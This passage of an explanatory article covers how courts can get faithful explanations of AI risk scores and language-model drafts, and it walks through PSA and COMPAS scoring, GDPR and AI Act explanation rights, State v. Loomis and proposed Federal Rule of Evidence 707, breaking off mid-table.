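# Explaining AI reasoning to courts: intelligibility, judicial oversight and resistance to manipulation

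## What is a legal AI explainer?

A legal AI explainer is software that gives a judge or litigant an account, in terms usable in legal reasoning, of why an AI system produced a particular output. It can be a component of that system or a separate tool. The word "explainer" comes from computer science. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses it for programs that either approximate a complicated model with a simple one or show which change to the input would reverse a model's decision.

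Courts need such tools because many AI models are "black boxes". In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) explains that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any person to understand or because a company keeps it secret. Judges encounter these models in criminal, administrative and civil cases. Deeks (2019) argues in the *Columbia Law Review* that judges should demand explanations, and that their demands would settle what "explainable AI" means in law.

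Most court AI is decision support, meaning software whose output a judge or other official considers before making the decision themselves. The judiciary of England and Wales committed to this arrangement in October 2026. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making".

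In a hypothetical case, a judge must decide whether to release a 22-year-old defendant before trial or hold him in jail. He has two prior offences and has missed one court hearing. The judge's screen shows a risk score of 60 out of 100, which a statistical model computed from his age, prior offences and court attendance. The software suggests detention for any score above 40. A language model has also drafted a page of fluent, well-organised reasons for detention, which appears below the score. The judge wonders how much weight to give the score and the draft reasons, and the defendant's lawyer wants to know how the model calculated the score.

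### Three kinds of system

The 60 is a statistical risk score. Developers build such a score from records of past defendants. They find which facts were associated with a later arrest or missed hearing and give each fact a weight. The software adds up the weights for each new defendant. Rudin reproduces a small scoring card for predicting arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for being aged 18 to 24 and further points for prior arrests, and subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A total of 1 corresponds to a risk of 50 per cent and a total of 2 to 73.1 per cent. The total itself is not a percentage, and the judge should not assume that 60 means a 60 per cent chance. Scores in use include COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and OxRec, which Sweden uses to predict whether inmates will reoffend (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025,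 *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*).

Developers train outcome-prediction models on the written facts and results of decided cases, and the models learn which words and phrases accompany which result. Given the facts of a new case, a model predicts the likely outcome without applying any legal rule. It can also rely on legally irrelevant words. Rudin gives a medical example in which a neural network that read x-rays relied on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine and was unrelated to the patient's condition. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict case outcomes. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, it cannot explain how it reached a specific prediction, so its users get a general description of the system.

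Language models analyse law or draft reasons by repeatedly computing which fragment of text is likely to come next, given their training and the text so far. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system that sorts cases into "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" and "inconclusive" and writes reasons for its choice, and a Rotterdam pilot in which a language model helps judges write criminal verdicts. Lee (2026) reports in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that Quebec's courts, by contrast, adopted guidelines against using generative AI for legal reasoning or for drafting reasons after a Quebec judge issued a judgment containing AI-invented case law. The hypothetical judge's draft would break those guidelines.

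That draft also does not explain the score. The language model received the 60 and wrote text to go with it, but did not compute the number itself. The judge therefore has two outputs to understand.

### Two routes to an explanation

A court can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. Rudin's example is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm derived from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The second rule fully explains the prediction for the invented defendant, who is 22 and has two priors. His lawyer can check both facts, and can see that at 24 the same record would have produced the opposite prediction. On the Broward County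 data, the three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses 130-odd factors.

That comparison concerns structured tables of facts about people. Free text is harder, and Metikoš and van Domselaar note that a rule requiring interpretable models could exclude language models from legal proceedings altogether, because they depend on large neural networks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody has tested it. Their example is attention, the part of a neural network that weights some words more than others. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that reading.

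The alternative is a post-hoc explanation: a separate method produces an account of the output afterwards, for a model that nobody can read directly. LIME, a widely known method, goes roughly like this:

1. Take the defendant's data and make many slightly altered copies.
2. Run the black-box model on each copy and record the score.
3. Fit a very simple model, such as a weighted sum, to those scores.
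4. Report the inputs with the largest weights.

The result is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. It might show that the missed hearing and the defendant's age raised his score the most. For a counterfactual explanation, the program instead searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. It might report that without the missed hearing the score would have been 38 and the software would not have suggested detention. To define "smallest", somebody has to decide how many years of age count for as much as one missed hearing.

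Post-hoc methods are popular because, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues observe in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), they put no limit on the model's complexity and do not require its owner to disclose it. They are also unstable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites work in which slightly different inputs produced dramatically different explanations for the same prediction, and concludes that such an explanation is worse than none in an institution that must reason consistently. That seems right if nobody has checked the explanation, but is less obvious if the court knows its error rate.

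### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the output, and its plausibility is the degree to which it convinces its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for keeping the two strictly apart, using the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending. They wrote that if the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

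Suppose the draft reasons attribute the score of 60 to the defendant's unstable housing and his missed hearing. The score has no input for housing, but any judge would find the explanation sensible. A judge who believed it might arrange a hostel place and consider the risk dealt with, even though the score would still be 60 if it were run again.

Rudin also gives the example of models that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the American data, a post-hoc method could produce the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". The rule would match the model's predictions fairly well but give a false account of what the model computes. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 when it fitted its own model, which included race, to COMPAS scores and concluded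 that COMPAS depended on race.

So agreement between the explainer and the model on real defendants does not show that the explainer is faithful. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more demanding check. It treats the explainer as a separate system that makes its own prediction from the same facts as the model. The explainer is faithful for a given person if the two predictions match for that person and still match when the facts are changed slightly. Rudin's false rule fails this check because changing only the defendant's race flips the rule's prediction but not the model's. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) includes a related check, which hides the words that the explanation marks as important and tests whether the prediction changes.

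Both checks require running the model, which the supplier (the organisation that builds or sells the system) can do but the defendant usually cannot. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also do not expect any post-hoc method to pass every test, because an explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere. They recommend that researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of case.

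### Who needs the explanation, and for what

A judge needs the explanation to decide how much weight to give the output, and the most useful thing it includes may be what the model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects many do not know this. A judge who thinks the score already reflects the seriousness of the charge will give it too little weight. If a different tool does include it, a judge who assumes otherwise will count it twice.

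The defendant needs the explanation to contest the decision. Often his best challenge is that the data about him are wrong. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype one per cent of the entries in a 130-item questionnaire, more than half of all questionnaires contain at least one error, so a plain list of what the system recorded about him may help him more than any account of the mathematics. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks four grounds for challenging an algorithmic decision and finds that explanations support only the two weakest. To show that the decision was not the one his facts warranted, he needs other evidence, for example that equally accurate models give different results for him. His lawyer also needs to know how the software is made and used. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, cite a study of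 public defenders who had access to performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case, partly because they could not work this out.

An appeal court needs to review the decision, possibly a year later. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) holds that every step of a legal decision must be justifiable, so that the public, and the parties through the appeal courts, can scrutinise it. A human official can usually give reasons afterwards, but, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, an AI system keeps no record of its decisions unless its designers build that in. The need for records is easy to overlook when buying the software, but the court cannot review the decision if nobody stored the inputs and the version of the model.

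Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The black box problem revisited* that the worry about black boxes is misplaced, because people make most of their decisions unconsciously and we understand a judge's mind less well than we understand a learning algorithm. They have a point about the ruling, since an appeal court looks for reasons that show the decision to be legally right, not for an account of what went on in the judge's brain. But the 60 enters the case more like a witness's report than a ruling, and a party may ask what a witness relied on.

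Finally, the supplier needs explanations to find and correct faults like the one in the x-ray network. Engineers can use explanations that are long, technical and provisional, and nobody involved wants to be misled. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative setting, in contrast to adversarial settings such as bail and sentencing, where the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it want different things. A supplier defending its product in court has little reason to give the defendant its engineers' list of known faults.

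These purposes can conflict even when everyone is honest. The judge has only minutes and wants a few lines, which may omit the entry that the defendant could have shown to be wrong. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, found a similar conflict in consumer credit. American law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, which tells applicants what counted most against them. A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change that would have led to approval. An applicant can get useful advice from it without learning which factor counted most against her. Mansi and colleagues add that explainers usually come with the system they explain, so designers tend to build them for the official who uses the system rather than the person it affects.

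### The central difficulty

Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and whoever writes it chooses what. Suppose the invented defendant's score would have been 38 without the missed hearing and 39 if he were 27, and that the missed hearing is a clerical error. If the explainer shows only the statement about age, the defendant learns nothing he can use, and the error stays in his file. Yet that explanation is true and would pass a test of faithfulness. Barocas and colleagues describe this as putting the person at the mercy of the decision maker, who may use the choice to help the person or to serve its own interests.

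An explainer could show the lawyer both statements, then twenty others, then a tool that lets her try any change she likes, but Barocas and colleagues warn that enough of these answers eventually reveal the model. Suppliers object because the model is their property, while courts worry that people who know what changes a score can manipulate it. Barocas and colleagues attribute such gaming to the fact that someone can change a recorded fact without changing the conduct it stands for.

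Rudin disputes this argument for secrecy, saying that a system people can game is probably badly designed. People should have to become more creditworthy to raise their credit score, for example. This holds when the model's inputs cause the outcome it predicts, and Barocas and colleagues say that only such inputs would prevent gaming. Many risk scores rely on looser correlations. Still, how much a court risks by disclosure depends on the inputs. The hypothetical defendant cannot change his age or his past offences, so publishing a score based on them gives him little to exploit and prevents the supplier from choosing the most flattering explanation. The same reasoning does not apply to the language model, because it reads documents written by the parties and has no short list of rules to publish.

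## What kind of explanation does the law require?

In Europe, judges must give reasons for their decisions under the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Metikoš and van Domselaar write that the article gives litigants a right to a reasoned judgment and a right to adversarial proceedings, which requires that litigants can see the relevant documents the court holds. They found no case law on what either right means when the judge has used AI.

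The European Court of Human Rights sets a modest standard. A judge must answer the arguments that could decide the case but may pass over the rest. The Court checks whether the judge gave adequate reasons, not whether the result was right. National law can be stricter.

The duty to give reasons serves several purposes. A judge who has to write down why a defendant should stay in jail before trial may notice flaws in the argument. The defendant cannot sensibly decide whether to appeal without knowing why he lost. Giving him reasons also shows respect, because it treats him as someone who can follow an argument and answer it. And since many judges are unelected, public reasons help to show that judges are applying the law and not their own preferences.

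What an explainer should produce depends on which purpose matters most. If the aim is to catch errors, an unfaithful explanation is nearly useless, because the lawyer will look in the wrong place. If the aim is respect, the court owes the defendant an explanation even when it would change nothing. Metikoš and van Domselaar favour a "relational" theory of fair procedure, in which litigants are people in a relationship with the court. They judge a right to an explanation by whether litigants can use it in practice.

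### Justification and cause

Legal reasons justify a decision. The judge states a rule, finds facts and argues that the rule applies to them. If the statute in the hypothetical bail case allows detention only when no lesser measure would bring the defendant to court, then to detain the defendant the judge has to explain why a curfew or a phone reminder would not be enough.

Most technical methods explain what caused a score, not why the law would permit detention. An explainer might show that the score would fall from 60 to 38 without the missed hearing, and that the defendant's age, 22, also raised it. Both statements could be faithful to the model, but no statute makes being 22 a ground for detention, and neither statement establishes that a person who scores 60 needs to be in jail.

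The language model's draft, by contrast, may cite the right statute and apply it sensibly, but it does not explain the score of 60. A court that relies on the score needs both a true account of what went into it and an argument about why those factors matter in law.

### Are human judges any easier to understand?

Some scholars think courts can do without the causal account. Brożek and colleagues divide the black-box worry into four problems: opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and lack of justification. They do not regard opacity as a genuine problem, and they hold that we understand a judge's mind less well than a learning algorithm. Appeal courts review a judge's reasons, and juries often give none. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights accepted jury verdicts without reasons as long as the accused can understand the verdict, for example from precise questions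 that the judge put to the jury. Taxquet won because the questions at his trial were too vague. If sound reasons are enough for a human decision, the argument goes, they should be enough for one that a judge made with AI.

The opposing view is that a party must be able to challenge whatever actually determined the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that a litigant who does not know how a system profiled him cannot say whether it relied on correct and reasonable grounds. They cite the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor".

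Courts sometimes care about what caused a decision, as well as the reasons given for it. A judgment by a bribed judge cannot stand, however good its reasons. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977) the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the trial judge had relied partly on confidential information that the defence never saw, a fault that better-written reasons would not have cured.

Courts also tolerate inscrutable judges because they have no alternative. Anyone with access to a risk model can rerun it with one fact changed as often as they like, which is impossible with a judge. A wrong weight in a widely sold risk score also affects every defendant scored with it, whereas a judge's quirk affects only that judge's cases.

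The inscrutability argument works better for some outputs than for others. If a language model suggests a legal argument, the judge can check the statute and the precedents and adopt the argument, which is no worse for having come from a machine. A draft can still influence a judge through what it omits, and checking its citations will not reveal the omissions. The 60 is a factual prediction that the judge cannot check by reading it, so a judge who relies on it is relying on the process that produced it.

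### The GDPR and the ten-euro phone contract

Of the rules discussed here, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to granting a right to know what influenced a decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed, the person affected generally has a right to contest it. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

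The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that her credit score was actually good, so she wanted to know what had happened.

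The Court held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can contest the decision. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

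The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful, so an explanation that satisfied CK but misdescribed the credit check would not comply. The judgment does not prescribe a technical method, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations can meet such duties when the parties' interests conflict.

The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow Austrian law to exclude access, as a rule, where it would compromise a company's trade secret. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must now take the matter to a data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests, rather than decide for itself, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes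 this as an in camera procedure, in which the judge examines the material in private. The customer may therefore see less than the judge does.

The word "solely" limits the GDPR right for litigants, because a judge who reads a score and then decides has not made a solely automated decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that the right would apply only to "robot judges", whereas courts are adopting tools that assist human ones. The Court of Justice had somewhat widened what counts as an automated decision in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), holding that computing a credit score can itself qualify if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. A civil litigant could try the same argument about a score that judges nearly always follow. The defendant in the bail case could not, because a separate EU directive governs how criminal courts and police handle personal data, and its right of access does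 not include the logic of a decision.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also covers tools that leave the decision to a human. Point 8(a) of its Annex III lists as high-risk those systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a set of facts. The hypothetical judge's drafting tool would probably qualify, but software that schedules hearings or removes names from judgments would not.

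Article 13 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that its users can interpret the output. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, ability to explain its output. These instructions go to the court, not to the litigant. Article 14 adds a requirement for human oversight.

Article 86 gives litigants their own right to an explanation. It applies when a court bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the litigant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The litigant can then require the court to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

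A court could meet that wording without explaining the score. It might reply that the judge consulted a risk score of 60, gave it moderate weight and detained the defendant mainly because of the missed hearing. That would cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the defendant would still not know how the software arrived at 60. He could argue for more by citing recital 171, an introductory paragraph of the Act, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

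Another problem is that these provisions apply from different dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Those sections include Article 13 and the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case. Article 86 is in a later chapter and kept its original date of 2 August 2026. The amending law entered into force only six days earlier, on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

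So Article 86 now applies, but it may not yet cover any system, because Article 6, which makes Annex III systems legally high-risk, is one of the postponed provisions. A litigant can argue that Annex III already identifies the systems concerned, but a court can answer that no system on the list is high-risk until December 2027. The court's reading seems more likely to prevail, because Article 6 also contains the exemptions that determine which listed tools count as high-risk. Even if the litigant won, the supplier would not yet have to give the court the information it needs for a good explanation.

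The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### A secret score at sentencing

The United States has no comparable general right, so defendants have relied on constitutional due process. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk on all three of the tool's scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

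The supplier, Northpointe, treated the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy without them, and compared his position to Gardner's. The court disagreed because Loomis had seen the scores and could check the answers and public records used to produce them. Such checks have some value, since clerks easily make mistakes in long questionnaires. But without the weights, Loomis could not tell whether a particular mistake had much effect on his scores.

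The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. A pre-sentence report that contains a score must also carry written warnings, including these:

- The supplier has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
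- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has completed a study validating the tool on Wisconsin's own population.

Wisconsin thus makes up for the missing causal explanation by requiring a fuller justification. If the judge's other reasons are good enough, nobody has to explain the score. But a judge can give sufficient reasons and still have been swayed by the score. Loomis's trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. That is a claim about what influenced his decision, however, and the inscrutability argument depends on our knowing very little about such influences.

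Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, and it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### Proposed Rule 707

When a party offers an AI output as evidence at trial, American law is more concerned with whether the output is reliable. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert who relies on an AI tool must show that the tool is reliable. But a witness need not be an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No evidence rule directly prevents this. The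 Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, is similarly worried about a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works.

The Committee published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. It would apply if a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert and the same conclusion would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would then have to meet the test in Rule 702, by showing that the output more likely than not

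1. will help the judge or jury,
2. rests on sufficient facts or data,
3. comes from reliable principles and methods, and
4. reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that supports free enterprise, objected that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Several critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer evidence without calling their experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right, since a party can already try to offer such evidence without proving its reliability, and the draft would make that harder.

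Other critics doubted that there was a problem to solve. One witness in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI conclusion without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the Committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be true, because the search covered only generative AI, which excludes most facial recognition, and unchallenged evidence rarely appears in published decisions.

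On 7 May 2026 the Committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. It revised the draft and planned further study. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" because most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. It requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

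Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, a court should usually consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. It should also consider whether the opposing party has received enough information about "how and why the process works".

Under the note, if nobody can explain an AI system, the court should usually find that the party relying on it has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. A good track record could therefore replace an explanation. This is a reasonable compromise for a jury that wants to know how often the system is wrong, but it helps the defendant less, because he needs to know whether the system is wrong about him and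 he cannot cross-examine it. The Committee acknowledges this concern and suggests that judges warn jurors against assuming that machine-generated evidence is reliable.

Progress since May has been slow. The revised draft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect. The Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether courts need the rule at all. LCJ, an association of defence lawyers and companies, asked the Committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to discuss whether parties can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin's article looks for a solution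 in the rule against hearsay. The Committee thinks that rule probably does not apply, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker.

### When the judge consults the AI

Rule 707 would not help the defendant in the bail case even if it were in force. It concerns evidence at trial, and the federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply to bail or sentencing. The larger problem is that evidence rules rely on one party to offer the evidence and defend it, and on the other to object. If a judge privately consults a chatbot, nobody has to prove that the answer is reliable, and the parties may never hear about it.

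In 2024 a judge in the Dutch province of Gelderland used ChatGPT to help estimate the average lifespan of solar panels, and mentioned this in the judgment. A party who first learns of such use from the judgment can respond only by appealing. The right to adversarial proceedings probably covers facts that a court obtains this way, since the parties should be able to comment on what the court relies on. Rule 201 similarly limits American federal judges by letting a party ask to be heard when a court accepts a fact that nobody has proved.

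The rules of evidence do not apply when judges ask a chatbot about the law or have it draft a paragraph. Judges have always researched the law in statutes and textbooks without telling the parties. The AI Act may not apply either. Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider intends, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider of a general chatbot usually does not intend it for judging cases. A court that officially adopted one for that purpose might itself become the provider under Article 25, but one judge's private query probably would not have this effect. That leaves the court's own guidelines, if it has any, and the duty to give reasons, which a judge can usually fulfil without mentioning the chatbot.

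| Rule | Who benefits | What they get | Does it reach a judge's own use of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6, European Convention on Human Rights | The parties | Reasons that answer the decisive arguments, and sight of relevant documents | Probably for facts that the judge got from AI. Unclear for legal research and drafting |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A person subject to a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | No, if the judge really decides. Possibly, in civil cases, if the judge draws strongly on a score |
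| AI Act, Article 13 | The court, as user of the system | Instructions for interpreting the output | From 2 December 2027, for tools intended for judicial use. Later for some older tools |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom the decision adversely affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On paper since 2 August 2026, but perhaps without effect until December 2027. Doubtful for general chatbots |
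| *State v. Loomis* | Defendants at sentencing in Wisconsin | The score and its inputs, written warnings and independent reasons, but not the weights | Yes, for COMPAS scores at sentencing |
| Draft Rule 707 (not in force) | A party facing AI evidence at a federal trial | Notice, and proof that the output is reliable | No |

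## How is a risk score explained?

Few of these rules name a technical method, so suppliers largely choose how to explain a score, though their options depend on how they built the tool. Anyone can work out a score by hand on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a well-known American tool, but the supplier of COMPAS, another well-known American tool, shares the weights only with its customers.

### The Public Safety Assessment

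The PSA predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss a hearing, whether he will be arrested for a new crime, and whether that crime will be violent. Its developers began with 746,525 cases of released defendants and 960 possible risk factors, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. They kept nine factors: age; whether the current offence is violent; any pending charge; earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent crimes; missed hearings in the past two years; older missed hearings; and any earlier sentence of incarceration.

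Each factor is worth a whole number of points. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on court risk tools, the points seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome such as a missed hearing. The developers apparently rounded the results so that officials could add them up easily.

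The defendant in the hypothetical bail case is 22, with two prior offences and one missed hearing. Suppose the offences were non-violent misdemeanours that did not lead to jail, he missed the hearing last year and he has no other charge pending. The scoring sheet in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives him these points:

| Fact | Points for missing a hearing | Points for a new arrest |
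|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total points | 3 | 4 |
| Final score, from 1 to 6 | 4 | 3 |

His second conviction adds no points, because one conviction scores the same as several. If the record of the missed hearing were a clerical error, his total for missing a hearing would fall to 1 point and his total for a new arrest to 3. His final score for missing a hearing would then drop from 4 to 2, but his final score for a new arrest would stay at 3, because 3 and 4 points both convert to that score. His lawyer can work all this out in a minute without asking anyone.

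The points are only part of the explanation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* requires each court system to write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. Each court system therefore decides what a score of 4 leads to, so a defendant who wants to know why the court's software suggested strict supervision needs to see the matrix as well as the sheet.

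### COMPAS

COMPAS is harder to describe because its supplier, equivant (formerly Northpointe), publishes little about it. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) relies on the company's guide for practitioners. The guide presents the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, vocational and educational problems, and history of noncompliance. The last three are themselves scores that the software computes from a questionnaire. The guide lists the questions but does not give the weights or explain how the software combines the answers.

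The COMPAS risk score has six inputs, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, which rejects critics' frequent claim that COMPAS uses 137 factors. The response says most of the 137 questions concern a defendant's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the questions. Six inputs and 26 questions are compatible, since a single input can combine a dozen answers. Counting 26 questions instead of 137 weakens Rudin's point about typing errors, but at the same one per cent error rate, about 23 per cent of defendants would still have a mistake among the answers that feed the violence score.

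The guide also seems to be wrong about age. According to its formula, each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, against their ages and looked at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. Those lowest scores formed a curve that fell more steeply at younger ages, whereas the guide's formula would produce a straight line. The company replied that the guide contained an informal description, not a technical one. Rudin and colleagues answered that the guide gives an equation. Their reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the company can check, but the company comes close to conceding the point in its reply. If the guide is wrong, the company's own explanation of its model was unfaithful, and agencies relied on it for years.

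The company says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the scoring process, but that statement doesn't cover defendants. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) reports that the eight inputs to one version of the tool, a pretrial scale, were public, but that only licensed users and "stakeholders" could get the weights. The company had developed that scale on 2,831 felony defendants from a single Michigan county and knew of no published outside study of how well it worked.

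### How well do the scores predict?

Researchers usually measure these tools by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released defendant who missed a hearing than to a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1.

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of six pretrial tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs in the review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Researchers in the field call AUCs above about 0.71 good to excellent. If a tool with an AUC of 0.71 is given 100 pairs of defendants, each with one person who went on to have the predicted outcome and one who did not, it ranks 29 of the pairs the wrong way round.

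*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined the PSA in 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico districts. It found AUCs of 0.713 for missed hearings, 0.678 for new crimes and 0.584 for the flag that marks people as likely to be violent. Among defendants with the lowest score for missing a hearing, 90 per cent appeared in court, compared with 48.5 per cent of those with the highest score. The violence flag separated defendants much less well. Of the people it marked, 87.3 per cent had no new violent offence, compared with 95.3 per cent of everyone else. A judge who sees only "violence flag: yes" could easily imagine a much higher risk.

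AUC measures only ranking, so it would not change if the supplier halved every score. Calibration measures whether a stated risk of 60 per cent comes true 60 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report it. A judge who wants to know what a score of 60 means needs calibration more than AUC.

### Dividing the score among the facts

A points system such as the PSA shows what each fact contributed. For models that combine facts in more complicated ways, suppliers often use feature attribution to estimate each fact's contribution. The best-known method uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing winnings among cooperating players.

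A simpler model than the one in the bail case might have just two inputs: whether the defendant has prior arrests and whether he has missed hearings. It would produce four possible scores.

| | No missed hearings | Missed hearings |
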